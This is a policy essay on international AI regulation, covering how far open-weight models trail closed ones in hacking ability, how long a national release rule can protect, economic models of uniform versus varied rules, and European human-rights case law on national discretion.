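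Raschka used a general capability index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis to measure how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones. For each major open-weight model, he counted the days from when a publicly available closed model first matched or beat its score to when the open model's weights became public. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind, since Claude Fable 5.1 had reached its level on 1 September. Kimi K3 had been 95 days behind, and Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, in 2024, 71 days. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 175 days behind when its weights came out on 1 December.

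The lag also grows by a day every day until a better open-weight model appears, and by 3 December K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind. The lag at release is only the shortest wait among the capabilities that the new model makes freely available. For example, K3.1 Pro also passed the lower score that Claude Fable 5 reached on 9 June, so that level may have been unavailable in open-weight models for up to 148 days.

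Using its own index, Epoch AI found in May 2026 that open-weight models had trailed by an average of four months since January. It had earlier estimated three months. Mozilla compared the length of the tasks that models can complete and estimated a lag of about 4.4 months.

The lag seems to be longer for hacking. In July 2026, AISI tested two Chinese open-weight models on 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw in a web application, and on simulated company networks that a model must break into step by step. The better of the two, Z.AI's GLM-5.2, matched closed models from four months earlier on the short tasks and one from nearly seven months earlier on the networks. AISI therefore put the lag at four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025. Its testers made no special effort to improve the open-weight models' performance, so the true lag may be slightly shorter.

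The open-weight models were also cheaper to run. One full attempt on a simulated network cost about $85 with the comparable closed models, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, the weaker of the two open-weight models.

Epoch AI's cybersecurity index shows a similar lag of six to seven months, although some of its scores are based on only a few tests. Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that the best open-weight model on the index in October, GLM-5.3, scored 160, between GPT-5.4 from March (157) and GPT-5.5 from April (162). Moonshot had not yet published K3.1 Pro's weights at that time.

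Part of the disagreement comes from the choice of tests. *How far behind are open models?* compared models on 17 benchmarks and found a lag of four to six months where the questions were public, but eight to ten months where they were private. Developers can train on public questions, deliberately or by accident, so public benchmarks may make open-weight models look closer to the frontier than they are. All these estimates also measure the lag from a closed model's public release. Raschka notes that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier with unreleased models, which would make the technical lag longer.

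Forecasts that open-weight models will catch up have done poorly so far. Dborin, in *Prediction*, examined a popular chart whose trend line implied they would do so on 3 December 2026, but Raschka measured a lag of 93 days on that date. For rules on hacking, the most useful estimate of the lag is four to seven months, because AISI tested hacking skill directly.

### Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026 Anthropic announced a model, Claude Mythos Preview, that it considered too good at hacking for general release. The company gave selected organisations access so they could find and repair flaws in important software first. Epoch AI put the initiative's value at more than $100 million. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete "The Last Ones", AISI's 32-step simulated attack on a company network, succeeding in three of ten attempts. The attack would take a human expert about 20 hours.

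OpenAI released GPT-5.5 the same month, on 23 April. Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) reports that the model completed the attack in two of ten attempts and did better than Mythos Preview on a range of shorter hacking exercises. The public could therefore buy access to comparable ability within weeks, though it ran on OpenAI's servers and with its safeguards.

Open-weight models took longer. In July, a little over three months after Mythos Preview, Kimi K3 completed the same attack once in ten attempts, days before Moonshot was due to publish the model's weights. K3 was not yet as capable as Mythos Preview. It reached step 17 on average, while the best American models averaged 28.5. In October GLM-5.3 was still five points below Mythos Preview on Epoch AI's cybersecurity index.

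The gap had probably closed by November. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that Moonshot's model matched Mythos 5, Anthropic's June successor to the Preview, on three new simulated networks. It was the first open-weight model to do so. According to Epoch AI, Mythos 5 was modestly better than the Preview, so a model with the Preview's abilities was free to download within about seven months of Anthropic restricting access to the Preview.

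Anthropic's restriction applied only to Anthropic, so OpenAI could offer similar abilities almost immediately. A US law could have restricted both companies, and the abilities might then have stayed scarce until sometime between late July and early November. The law could not have kept them scarce much longer, because it would not have applied to Moonshot, which is in Beijing.

According to Epoch AI, some sceptics point out that the release of GPT-5.5 led to no catastrophe, although the model was about as capable as Mythos Preview on many tests. This is a reason to doubt the most alarming predictions. But OpenAI could block dangerous requests and close accounts, so the release is weak evidence about what would happen if anyone could download a model with the same abilities.

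### Kimi K3.1 Pro

Moonshot tried to make its open release of K3.1 Pro safer by removing cyber-related data from the model's training text and from the practice tasks it used to improve the model, while keeping general coding. The company said it did not want its open weights to "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability", AsiaOne reports.

Moonshot also trained a version without the cuts and tested both versions on finding and exploiting real software flaws. Constantin (2026) reports in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* that the version without the cuts solved 90.5% of the tasks and the released version solved 81%. Kimi K3, which is three months older, had solved 33.3%.

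The cuts doubled the failure rate, from 9.5% to 19%. Yet the released model kept five-sixths of the other version's improvement over K3 (47.7 of 57.2 percentage points), probably because general programming skill carries over to hacking. A model that can read unfamiliar code, find a mistake and test a repair has already learned much of what it needs to exploit the mistake. Stricter filtering of the data might remove more of the hacking skill, but at some point it would also make the model worse at programming, which is much of what Moonshot's customers pay for.

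Filtering training data still has an advantage over training a model to refuse. A user who removes the refusals regains skills the model already has, but would have to teach it anything it never learned, which takes data, computing power and expertise, although far less than training a new model from scratch.

The benefit to the rest of the world was smaller than these scores suggest, because attackers can choose among open-weight models. According to Moonshot, DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash scored 85.7% on the same test. The cuts therefore left the best freely available score at 85.7% rather than 90.5%, a reduction of 4.8 points, or about half the drop in Moonshot's own score. If DeepSeek had made similar cuts, both companies' efforts would have achieved more.

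### How long one country's rule can protect

Suppose a country forbids its developers to release a model with some dangerous capability for T months. Open-weight models from countries without such a rule reach the same capability L months after the restricted model was ready. The capability then stays out of free circulation for a protected period P, which is whichever of the two is shorter:

P = min(T, L)

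If the rule lasts twelve months and the lag is five, anyone can download an equivalent model after five months. For the other seven, the rule still keeps a useful product from law-abiding customers but no longer keeps the capability from attackers. If the rule lasts only three months, long enough to finish a set of safety tests, it keeps the capability from attackers for all three. One country can therefore enforce a delay for testing by itself, as long as the tests take less time than the lag, but it can't enforce a permanent ban this way.

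The rule can extend the protected period beyond L only if it binds those who publish weights. The period then depends on the lag of the best publisher that remains free to publish. Raschka's figures for 3 December can illustrate this, though they measure general capability rather than hacking. The best Chinese open-weight model was 93 days behind, and the best American one was 177 days behind.

| Which publishers the rule binds | Lag of the best free publisher |
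|---|---|
| None | 93 days (Kimi K3.1 Pro) |
| American only | 93 days (Kimi K3.1 Pro) |
| Chinese only | 177 days (Amazon Ergo) |
| Both | The lag of the best publisher in any other country |

On these figures, an American rule on publishing weights would add no protection by itself, because attackers could use Kimi. A Chinese rule would add 84 days, and a joint rule would add more. The length of the protected period depends much more on which countries take part than on how many, because countries without a leading open-weight developer would not extend it by signing.

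The formula treats the lag as fixed, but a release rule may lengthen it. If followers learn partly by distilling the leading models, keeping those models from the public slows the followers down. The American rule on rented chips may also lengthen the lag by slowing Chinese laboratories. The formula also leaves out theft, which could end the protected period on the first day. L is therefore a rough guide to how long protection lasts.

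### What defenders can do with the delay

Even a lag of a few months is useful to defenders. AISI describes it as preparation time, in which defenders with access to the best closed models can act before similar abilities become available without safeguards. Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview to give defenders this time. Once a flaw has been fixed, attackers can't use a later model to exploit it against anyone who has installed the fix.

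Whether the lag is long enough depends on how quickly repairs reach users. Suppose software companies need 60 days to find and fix the flaws a new model can exploit and 30 days to test and ship the updates, and their customers need 45 days to install them (these figures are invented). The whole process takes 135 days. If the lag is five months, or about 150 days, customers are protected about two weeks before it ends, but if it is 93 days, they are exposed for six weeks.

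Repairs can even help attackers for a while, because developers of open-source software often publish a fix in their code before the update reaches users, and the fix shows where the flaw was. Lee (2026) reports in *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap* that GLM-5.3 turned such fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks on six releases, at about $1,000 each. The attacks needed only one click from the victim. To benefit from the delay, defenders therefore have to ship repairs faster as well as find more flaws.

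As long as the lag lasts, each new closed model gives defenders with access to it better tools than attackers who depend on open weights. But the danger can grow even if the lag stays the same. AISI concluded in December that the gap had broadly held since July, while the hacking ability of openly available models had risen. A hospital that never updates its old equipment becomes easier to attack with each new open-weight model, whether the lag is three months or seven.

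The case for short delays is weaker for biological weapons. A software company can patch millions of machines in a day, whereas new vaccines, stockpiles and checks on orders of synthetic DNA can take years to put in place. AISI's estimate covers only hacking, so the lag in biology could be quite different. If it were also about five months, defenders would get only a small part of the time they need, and a national release rule would achieve little unless the countries whose developers publish the leading weights also took part.

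## Measuring how much variation is tolerable

Federal states have long had to deal with harm that crosses their internal borders, such as pollution. To decide which level of government should set a rule, economists compare the loss from applying one rule to places that differ with the loss from letting each place set its own rule without regard to its effects on others.

### Oates's decentralisation theorem

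Wallace Oates, an American economist, formalised this comparison in his 1972 book *Fiscal Federalism*. His decentralisation theorem covers services whose benefits stay within one area and which a local government can provide as cheaply as the central government. If each local government picks the best level of service for its own residents, the result is at least as good as any single level the central government could impose everywhere. Each area could have picked the uniform level, so it departs from that level only when its residents gain. The gain from choosing separately grows with the differences between areas.

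The result changes when benefits cross borders. Each area still bears the full burden of its own rule but gets only part of the benefit, so it chooses a rule that is too weak. If enough of the benefit goes to other areas, a common rule does better even though it fits some areas badly.

*A Reconsideration of Environmental Federalism* (Oates, 2001) distinguishes three kinds of pollution problem. A tonne of carbon dioxide has the same effect on the climate wherever it is emitted, so climate change needs a common solution. Drinking water is at the other extreme, because the people who drink it also pay to clean it. Pollutants such as those that cause acid rain fall in between, because they harm the area that emits them and some of its neighbours. Oates considers this third kind the most common. Uniform standards are generally not the best way to deal with it, because the amount of pollution crossing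 each border varies.

Economists have estimated the cost of uniform drinking water standards. US federal law sets the same limits nationwide, although cleaning water costs far less per household in a big city than in a village. In a 1999 study described by Oates, Dinan and colleagues examined the limit on one group of radioactive contaminants. They estimated that, after counting the health benefits, the limit cost each household on the smallest water systems $650 or more a year. Only households on the largest systems gained on balance.

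The effects of AI rules also range from local to global. A ban on AI in schools is a local matter, like tap water quality. Publishing a model's weights is more like emitting carbon dioxide, because an attacker can use a copy equally well wherever its developer is based. Many duties on frontier developers fall somewhere in between.

### An illustration with two countries

Suppose two countries each choose how strictly to regulate some AI activity (all the numbers here are invented). Country i's strictness is s_i, the other country's is s_j, and country i's net gain is:

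gain_i = b·s_i + k·b·s_j − (c_i/2)·s_i²

The first term is the protection country i gets from its own strictness, at b per unit. The second is the protection it gets from the other country's strictness. The leak share, k, is the value of one unit of a country's strictness to the other country, as a fraction of its value at home. At k = 0 no protection crosses the border, and at k = 1 each unit protects both countries equally. The last term is the cost of strictness, which rises faster as the rule gets stricter.

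Suppose b = 1 and strictness costs the second country twice as much as it costs the first (c1 = 1, c2 = 2), perhaps because the second has a larger AI industry to slow down. A country that considers only itself raises its strictness to b/c_i, beyond which one more unit would cost more than it is worth at home. The first country therefore chooses 1 and the second chooses 0.5. These choices don't depend on k, because neither country counts the benefit to the other.

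The table gives the two countries' combined gain from these separate choices, from the best single rule for both, and from the best uniform floor.

| Leak share (k) | Separate rules | Best single rule | Best floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.750 | 0.667 | 0.750 |
| 0.25 | 1.125 | 1.042 | 1.141 |
| 0.5 | 1.500 | 1.500 | 1.563 |
| 1 | 2.250 | 2.667 | 2.667 |

At k = 0, separate rules do better than the single rule (0.75 versus 0.67), as Oates's theorem predicts. The two tie at 1.5 when k = 0.5, and the single rule does better when k is higher.

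At k = 0.5, a floor of 0.75 does better than either, with a combined gain of 1.5625. The first country stays at 1, and the second has to move up from 0.5 to 0.75. Each extra unit of strictness is now worth 1.5 to the two countries together. An extra unit costs the second country 1 when its strictness is 0.5, 1.5 at 0.75 and 2 at 1. Raising its strictness to 0.75 is therefore worth the cost, but going on to 1, as the single rule requires, is not. The height of the floor matters, since a floor of 1 would bring the combined gain back down to 1.5.

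Larger differences between countries justify more variation. If strictness costs the second country three times as much as the first, the single rule does not catch up with separate rules until k reaches 1. In this model, the break-even leak share is half the proportion by which the second country's cost exceeds the first's:

k* = (c2 − c1) / (2·c1)

If the costs differ by 20%, a single rule is better than separate rules once the leak share, the fraction of the risk that crosses the border, passes 0.1. If they differ by more than a factor of three, a single rule is not better at any leak share up to 1, although a modest common minimum still helps. A government that wants a single rule therefore needs to know both the cost difference and the leak share.

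When one country tightens its rules, the small benefits to each other country can add up. If a unit of strictness is worth 5% as much to each of ten other countries as it is at home, those ten together gain half as much as the country that adopts it. Looking at one pair of countries at a time would therefore understate the case for a common minimum.

Koethenbuerger (2007), in *Revisiting the "Decentralization Theorem"*, analysed a similar two-region model, but with diminishing benefits. A common rule was again better when spillovers were high enough, but below that point a rise in spillovers could increase the advantage of separate rules. In the illustration, that advantage grows from 0.083 at k = 0 to 0.094 at k = 0.125, because separate choices at first produce more total strictness than the best single rule (1.5 units against 1.33), so there is more to spill over. Evidence of a small rise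 in spillovers is therefore not enough to justify a single rule.

In theory, the two countries could do better by agreeing on a different requirement for each. At k = 0.5, the ideal is 1.5 for the first country and 0.75 for the second, which gives the two countries a total of 1.6875. But whoever sets the requirements would have to know each country's costs, and Koethenbuerger notes that governments have reasons to misrepresent such information. A country that could get a lower requirement by claiming high costs would tend to exaggerate them. Setting a floor requires less information, because the first country decides for itself how far to exceed it.

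### When the laxest country decides

In the illustration, more strictness in either country always protects someone. Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, showed that many shared goods work differently. The smallest contribution determines how much everyone gets of a weakest-link good, while the largest determines it for a best-shot good. A common example of a weakest link is a low-lying island where each landowner builds a stretch of sea wall, and the sea comes in over the lowest stretch however high the others are.

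Now suppose each country gains min(s1, s2), the lower of the two levels of strictness, minus the same costs as before. The first country would like both to choose 1. But if the second chooses 0.5, going beyond 0.5 would cost the first country money without adding protection, so it also drops to 0.5. Their combined gain is then 0.625. The best common level is two-thirds, which raises the combined gain to 0.667.

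With a weakest link, differences in cost justify a lower common level than the first country would like, and perhaps some help for the second country with its costs, but they no longer justify different rules. Agreement may also be easier, at least at first, because the countries only need to trust each other to reach a higher level. If each expects the other to choose 0.2, neither gains by going higher alone, yet both would be better off at 0.5.

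In experiments reported in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest-Link/Best-Shot Models of Public Goods*, Harrison and Hirshleifer found that people free rode least on weakest-link goods and most on best-shot goods. A table by the economist Scott Barrett, reproduced by AI Impacts (2016), lists securing nuclear materials and eradicating diseases as weakest-link problems. Barrett considers international cooperation necessary for these problems "to establish universal minimum standards".

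AI risks do not all have the same structure.

| Risk or benefit | Structure | Effect of strictness in one country |
|---|---|---|
| Theft of a model stored in several countries | Weakest link | Little, if a thief can copy the weights from a laxer country |
| Misuse of a capability once open-weight models have it | Weakest link among countries whose developers can publish such a model | Protects until a developer in a laxer country publishes |
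| Accidents in training and testing | Sum, with a high leak share | Reduces the accidents that country's developers cause |
| Harm to pupils from AI in schools | Local | Protects that country's pupils |
| Safety research | Often best shot | One breakthrough can help everyone |

*Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues, 2025) applies the weakest-link idea more widely. It recommends basic safety capabilities and monitoring wherever developers build or deploy AI, because unsafe development anywhere could endanger everyone. It compares this to disease surveillance.

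But even when one failure could harm the whole world, the risk may not be a weakest-link problem, because one country may be able to lower the total risk by itself. Suppose developers in each of two countries have a 2% chance of causing a catastrophe in a given year, independently of each other. The chance of at least one catastrophe is 3.96%. If one country halves its risk to 1% and the other changes nothing, the total falls to 2.98%. With small risks like these, the leak-share model with k close to 1 is a good approximation.

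If one country is much more careless, the problem looks more like a weakest link. With risks of 1% and 30%, the total is 30.7%. Halving the careful country's risk would lower the total by only about a third of a percentage point, while halving the careless country's risk would lower it by almost 15 points. Arce and Sandler (2001), in *Transnational public goods*, use the term "weaker-link" for cases between a weakest link and a simple sum. For such risks, rules stricter than the common minimum still have some value, but raising standards in the laxest country matters most.

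A common minimum against open-weight misuse also doesn't need to cover every country, only the few whose developers could publish a dangerous model. Without them, one country's release rule delays misuse by at most the few months by which open-weight models trail closed ones. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) similarly argues that, for coordination in general, regulation need not be identical everywhere, but countries do have to attend to the gaps created by cross-border development, deployment and use.

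### Anthropic's six-week delay

Nobody seems to have measured the leak share of a frontier safety rule. Carbon leakage is a different measure, since it counts how much of one country's emissions cut is offset by increases in other countries. But forecasters have estimated how much one company's restraint achieves, and their figure illustrates what a government can and can't learn from such an estimate.

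In November 2026 Anthropic postponed pretraining, the first large stage of training, for its next model. *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks* (Gangwar, 2026) reports that the start moved from November to January. The company wanted time to improve security and alignment (making a model's behaviour match what its developers intend). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the delay could last longer if progress was unsatisfactory by January (Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*).

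The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, put the delay into its model of AI progress. In the model, dangerous capabilities arrive a median of only two to three days later (Lifland 2026, *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*). The group thinks this slightly underestimates the effect.

Two to three days is about 5% to 7% of six weeks. Anthropic itself, rather than its domestic or foreign competitors, may make up much of the other 93% or more, because it paused only the pretraining run and kept doing research. Its staff can keep finding better methods with the models they already have, and use them when the run starts. Time recovered this way would not move any risk across a border.

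The figure also doesn't measure who benefits. If dangerous capabilities arrive two or three days later, people in every country get roughly the same extra time, so the leak share of that benefit could be close to 1. In the illustration's terms, the estimate suggests that b is small, meaning this kind of delay gives everyone little extra time. The estimate doesn't count any security improvements Anthropic makes during the six weeks, which could be worth more than the extra days.

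The forecasters could estimate how much of the delay foreign developers undo by running their model twice, once with every developer in the world observing the delay and once with only American developers observing it, and comparing the results. A government would still have to estimate separately how the benefit of the remaining delay is divided between countries.

A rule's scope can matter more than its nominal length. Anthropic also committed to wait 14 days before using each new frontier model to develop its successors. Lifland estimates that if developers kept to this wait throughout a period of rapid AI progress, it would delay full automation of AI research by about two weeks and automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four. Both delays are much longer than two or three days because the wait applies to every new model, and slower progress on one model delays the next. Gould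 and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the same forecasting model and found that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days and a 60-day wait by 126. Research continues during these waits too, but with a slightly older model.

All these estimates depend heavily on the forecasting model. *AI Takeoff* (ronbodkin, 2026) adapted the AI Futures model and assumed that AI improves more slowly at judging which research results will hold up in real use. This moved the forecast date for AI that can automate nearly all white-collar work from June 2027 to February 2029. An estimate of two or three days from a model this sensitive is useful for comparing policies but much less useful as a prediction.

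Lifland and Amodei also disagree about how much time safety requires. Lifland thinks that getting the risk very low would take many years of slowdown, far longer than the American lead over China, so the United States would probably need an international agreement. He reads Amodei as saying that a domestic slowdown may be enough. A country with a lead of a few months can do the safety work under its own rules if the work takes only that long, but if it takes years, a developer abroad will reach the same capabilities first unless that developer's government also acts.

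### What the model leaves out

In the illustration, k is known, but governments would have to guess it. Suppose they know only that k is either 0.2 or 0.8. Compared with separate rules, a floor of 0.75 loses 0.0125 if k is 0.2 and gains 0.1375 if it is 0.8. The floor is worthwhile on average if the chance that k is 0.8 is above 1 in 12. This threshold would differ with other numbers, but a government can calculate it without a precise estimate of k.

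Some mistakes are also harder to correct than others. Countries can't recall a model's published weights, but they can lower a floor that turns out to be too strict, although reaching agreement may take years. Blomquist and colleagues expect safety measures to be far harder to add after deployment than to build in earlier. This strengthens the case for a floor where the harm would be permanent. But strict rules can do permanent harm too, for instance if they delay a model that would have helped find a treatment for patients who can't wait.

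The illustration also leaves out what governments learn from trying different rules. Several American states tried emissions trading in the 1970s and 1980s, and Oates doubts that the United States would otherwise have adopted its national trading system for sulphur in 1990. A floor allows experiments with stricter rules and with different ways of meeting the same requirement, but not with weaker rules. If a required test were useless, the participating countries couldn't find that out by comparing themselves with one that didn't require it.

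Different rules also cost companies money. Oates gives the example of car makers, who would have to build 50 versions of each car if every American state set its own emissions standard. Letting each state choose between two standards keeps some variation at a much lower cost.

Another assumption of the model is that governments do what is best for their own residents. In practice, they may weaken rules to attract investment. Oates found little evidence of this race to the bottom in American pollution policy. In one study, states spent more on pollution control when their neighbours had stricter rules, while lax neighbours had no apparent effect. Some later studies, though, found that polluting firms favoured areas with lighter regulation. The pressure to weaken rules may be stronger for frontier AI than for ordinary industry, because governments also fear falling behind rivals in military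 power.

A floor can reduce safety if it applies to the wrong companies. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025) models a developer of general-purpose AI and the specialists who adapt its product for particular uses. A weak minimum that applies only to the specialists can leave the product less safe than no regulation would, for instance because the developer leaves more of the safety work to them. In the paper's worked example, regulating only the developer made the product slightly safer. Countries could respond to each other in the same way, but the illustration assumes that the first country keeps its strictness at 1 when a floor raises the second's.

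Finally, a floor can raise the combined gain while leaving one country worse off. At k = 0.5, the floor of 0.75 raises the first country's gain from 0.75 to 0.875 but lowers the second's from 0.75 to 0.6875, so the second country would refuse it. If the first country paid the second 0.1, both would be better off than under separate rules. The first country could instead offer to raise its own strictness to 1.25 if the second accepted the floor, which would give the first country 0.84 and the second 0.81.

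The second kind of deal works only if each country can reduce a risk to the other. Oates contrasts countries that share a lake, where each can offer to pollute less, with countries along a river, where only the one upstream can. Most countries are downstream in frontier AI. Brazil, for example, would benefit from stricter testing in the United States and China, but it has no leading developers to restrain in exchange. It would have to offer something else, such as access to its market, and smaller countries have less of that to offer.

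## How the European Court of Human Rights sets national discretion

Governments lack most of the numbers that the economic model needs. Courts regularly decide without such numbers how far countries may differ, and the European Court of Human Rights has a well-developed method for doing so. The Court hears complaints that a member state of the Council of Europe, a 46-country human rights organisation separate from the EU, has breached the European Convention on Human Rights. It leaves each state some room to judge for itself before it finds a breach. Lawyers call this room the margin of appreciation, from a French word for assessment.

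### The Little Red Schoolbook

The Court explained the doctrine at length in the *Handyside case* (1976). Richard Handyside, a London publisher, planned to publish *The Little Red Schoolbook* on 1 April 1971. It was a Danish reference book for pupils aged twelve and up, and 26 of its 208 pages were about sex. Translations had already appeared in Belgium, France, West Germany, Italy and several other European countries. The police seized about 1,200 of the 20,000 copies in two raids. An English court fined Handyside £50 for possessing obscene books for gain, and the police destroyed the copies they had seized.

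Handyside complained that Britain had violated freedom of expression, which Article 10 of the Convention protects. A state may restrict this freedom if the restriction has a basis in law, pursues a legitimate aim and is "necessary in a democratic society". Britain's statute on obscene publications met the first condition. Handyside argued that obscenity was a pretext for silencing a small political publisher. The Court instead accepted that the aim was to protect the morals of the young, partly because the authorities had let a revised edition circulate with its anti-authoritarian passages intact.

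The remaining question was whether the restriction was necessary. The Court interpreted "necessary" as somewhere between "indispensable" and merely "useful" or "desirable". A restriction must meet a pressing social need and be proportionate to its aim. The Court left the first assessment of that need to national authorities, because European countries had no common conception of morals and each country's authorities knew its society better than an international judge could. Even within England, the seven experts who testified for the prosecution and the nine who testified for Handyside disagreed sharply about what the book would do to children.

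Handyside pointed out that most other member states had let the book circulate. The Court replied that each state had responded to the situation on its own territory, so the English decision was not a breach just because others had allowed the book. It gave a similar answer about Northern Ireland, where the authorities had taken no action.

But the Court also held that the national margin "goes hand in hand with a European supervision". So the judges looked at the statute, the way the English courts had applied it and the book itself, and then asked whether the reasons for the restriction were "relevant and sufficient". They voted thirteen to one that there was no breach of Article 10.

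The English and French decisions each had little effect on children in the other country. In the economic model's terms, the leak share was close to zero, which made it easy to accept different rules. The English decision was also reversible. EachOther's *The Little Red Schoolbook* notes that the uncensored text came out in Britain in 2014. A government that lets a developer publish a dangerous model's weights can't claim that the decision has little effect abroad or that it can be reversed.

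The dissenting judge, Hermann Mosler, objected that over 90% of the copies had reached the public and that the authorities had apparently done nothing about them. In Mosler's view, a measure that could not achieve its aim was not necessary, unless it failed for reasons outside the authorities' control. A ban on publishing weights raises the same problem when an equivalent foreign model is already free to download. The government doesn't control the foreign publisher, but it can foresee that its ban will have little effect.

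### What widens or narrows the margin

The margin depends first on what is at stake. It tends to be narrow for rights that are crucial to a person's private life or identity, and wide for economic and social policy. A state therefore has considerable room to impose costs on AI companies for the sake of safety. But companies have some rights under the Convention, including property rights, which can cover trade secrets that a safety audit might expose.

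The second factor is European consensus, the degree of agreement among the member states' laws. The margin is wider if states disagree about how important an interest is, or about how best to protect it. For example, governments may all want to prevent AI-assisted cyberattacks but disagree about whether to require outside audits. That disagreement would support discretion over audits, but it would be a poor reason to let a country ignore cyberattacks.

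The Court also considers whether national authorities are better placed than it is to judge. In *Handyside*, English judges were better placed because the case required knowledge of English society. Uncertainty can also widen the margin, because an international court has little basis for imposing one answer where experts or moral traditions are divided. In *Evans v. the United Kingdom* (2007), the Court gave Britain a wide margin over the use of frozen embryos because IVF raised sensitive moral questions and European states had no common approach.

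The quality of the national decision process also affects how much discretion the Court allows, as *Animal Defenders International v. the United Kingdom* (2013) shows. A campaign group wanted to advertise on television against the treatment of primates, but a 2003 British statute banned all paid political advertising on television and radio. The group's message concerned a matter of public interest, so the United Kingdom's margin was in principle narrow. The Court still upheld the ban by nine votes to eight.

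The Court gave considerable weight to how Britain had reached its decision. An official committee had reviewed the ban in 1998. The government then consulted on a draft, several specialist bodies examined whether it complied with the Convention, and Parliament passed the law without a dissenting vote. Two British courts later analysed the ban in detail. Britain had lost an earlier case over its ban on prisoners voting, in which the Court found no sign of a recent substantive debate in Parliament.

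The Court also accepted that a general rule can be better than case-by-case decisions, even if it produces some hard cases. Deciding which campaign groups were acceptable could have led to uncertainty, litigation and accusations of bias. Compute thresholds for frontier models are rough, but they have the same advantage over case-by-case decisions.

How far this deference should go is disputed. Voorhoof (2013), in *European Court of Human Rights*, calls the judgment controversial and notes that it departs from the Court's earlier approach to political advertising. The majority said the central question was not whether Britain could have adopted a less restrictive rule. Yet the Council of Europe's *The European Convention on Human Rights and The European Social Charter*, a guide to how these treaties apply to AI, includes use of the least restrictive means in the test of necessity.

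Five of the dissenting judges argued that a careful parliamentary debate could help explain why a restriction was needed but could not make it compatible with the Convention. Theirs is the better view for AI safety, because a legislature can study a rule thoroughly and still give little thought to foreigners, who have no vote. Careful study should count in a rule's favour only if it covered the people the rule puts at risk.

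### The Convention as a floor

The Convention sets minimum protections for rights, and Article 53 (formerly Article 60) lets states exceed them. In *Handyside*, the Court relied partly on this article to explain why Northern Ireland's failure to act against the book did not count against England's restriction of it. The Convention allowed England to restrict the book but did not require other jurisdictions to do the same.

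This floor is not fully uniform. In 2001 the Court found that a Swiss ban on political advertising violated the rights of another animal protection group, yet in *Animal Defenders* it upheld the British ban. The five dissenters considered the two bans essentially identical and called the different outcome a "double standard" in a treaty whose minimum standards should apply equally everywhere. The majority had reasons for distinguishing the cases, including Britain's more thorough review, but a lawyer could hardly have predicted from the Convention's text that the British ban would survive.

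A wide margin can therefore let countries interpret a common minimum differently. That may be tolerable for political advertising, since a stricter rule in one country does not affect viewers elsewhere. For the security of model weights, it could defeat the purpose of the minimum, because a thief would target the country that interprets it most loosely.

### Duties to control private companies

Most of the cases so far concern states that did too much, but the Convention also covers states that do too little, which is the worry with a weak AI safety rule. People can bring a case against a state that failed to protect them from a private company, even though the Convention does not bind companies directly. Lawyers call the state's duty to act a positive obligation.

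The Council of Europe's *CDDH Handbook on Human Rights and Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a guide for officials, collects the relevant rulings. The Court asks whether the authorities could reasonably have been expected to prevent the harm. A state can be responsible if it failed to take an available measure that had a real prospect of changing the outcome or reducing the harm, and the victim does not have to show that the measure would certainly have worked.

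Some of these duties resemble frontier AI rules. *Öneryıldız v. Turkey* (2004) arose from a methane explosion at a rubbish tip in Istanbul that killed 39 people. The Court held that regulation of dangerous activities must include procedures for finding shortcomings in the process and errors by those responsible. Incident reporting serves much the same purpose. In *Vilnes and Others v. Norway* (2013), brought by former North Sea divers, the Court held that the duty to inform people about dangers also covers risks that have not yet materialised. A published risk assessment of a new model would fit that reasoning.

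States generally have a wide margin in choosing how to meet these duties, but it shrinks as the threat becomes more serious. The Council of Europe concludes that the margin for regulating AI companies "could be significantly limited" where AI poses serious risks to human rights. A government could still choose between measures such as licensing, inspections and mandatory audits, but it would struggle to justify no effective safeguard against a known threat to life.

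This conclusion extrapolates from other industries. When the handbook appeared in January 2026, the Court had not ruled directly on AI, though it had decided a Russian case involving facial recognition. The handbook does not bind the Court or predict its future rulings. The United States and China are also outside the Convention, so even a strict ruling would not bind the two countries where most frontier developers are based. It is also hard to say whether the duties extend to people harmed abroad, as the Court's climate rulings show.

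### The duty of a pioneer

A country that leads in a technology may argue that the laws of countries with less experience of it are no guide. Britain made this argument in *S. and Marper v. the United Kingdom* (2008). The police in England had arrested two people. A court acquitted one, a child, of attempted robbery, and prosecutors dropped the harassment case against the other. The police still kept both people's fingerprints, cell samples and DNA profiles, and the law let them do so indefinitely.

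By September 2005, Britain's database held about 181,000 profiles that the police would have had to destroy under the earlier law. The police had linked 8,251 of them to material from crime scenes, in cases that included 109 murders. These figures did not show how many links had led to convictions, or whether permanent storage had been necessary. In most of the government's examples, the police had matched a new suspect to an old crime scene, which they could have done without keeping the profile permanently.

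The Court accepted that the larger database had helped to fight crime, but ruled unanimously that the law went too far. It let the police keep material from suspects of any age, even for minor offences, with no time limit. Most other member states with DNA databases required the police to destroy such material at once or within a limited period. Even Scotland kept it only for adults charged with violent or sexual offences, for three years with a possible two-year extension.

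This strong consensus narrowed Britain's margin, and its lead over other states in new technology did not widen it. The Court said that a state that claims a pioneer role in new technology "bears special responsibility for striking the right balance". The Council of Europe's handbook repeats the principle in its discussion of AI.

The principle helps answer a leading AI country that dismisses the safety laws of countries without frontier developers. The leading country has the best access to the models and usually the first evidence of what they can do, so it is reasonable to expect more of it. Britain's figures are also relevant to AI. A government that exempts its developers from testing should have to show that the exemption itself brings benefits, which is harder than showing that AI does.

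But *S. and Marper* concerned police use of a technology, and no ruling has yet applied the pioneer principle to a state that regulates private AI developers too weakly. The Court in *S. and Marper* could also compare Britain with many countries that had DNA databases and chose to limit them. Few countries have frontier AI developers, and many have no frontier safety law. If a court treated the absence of such laws as disagreement among states, it would give states the widest margin when a technology is newest and least regulated.

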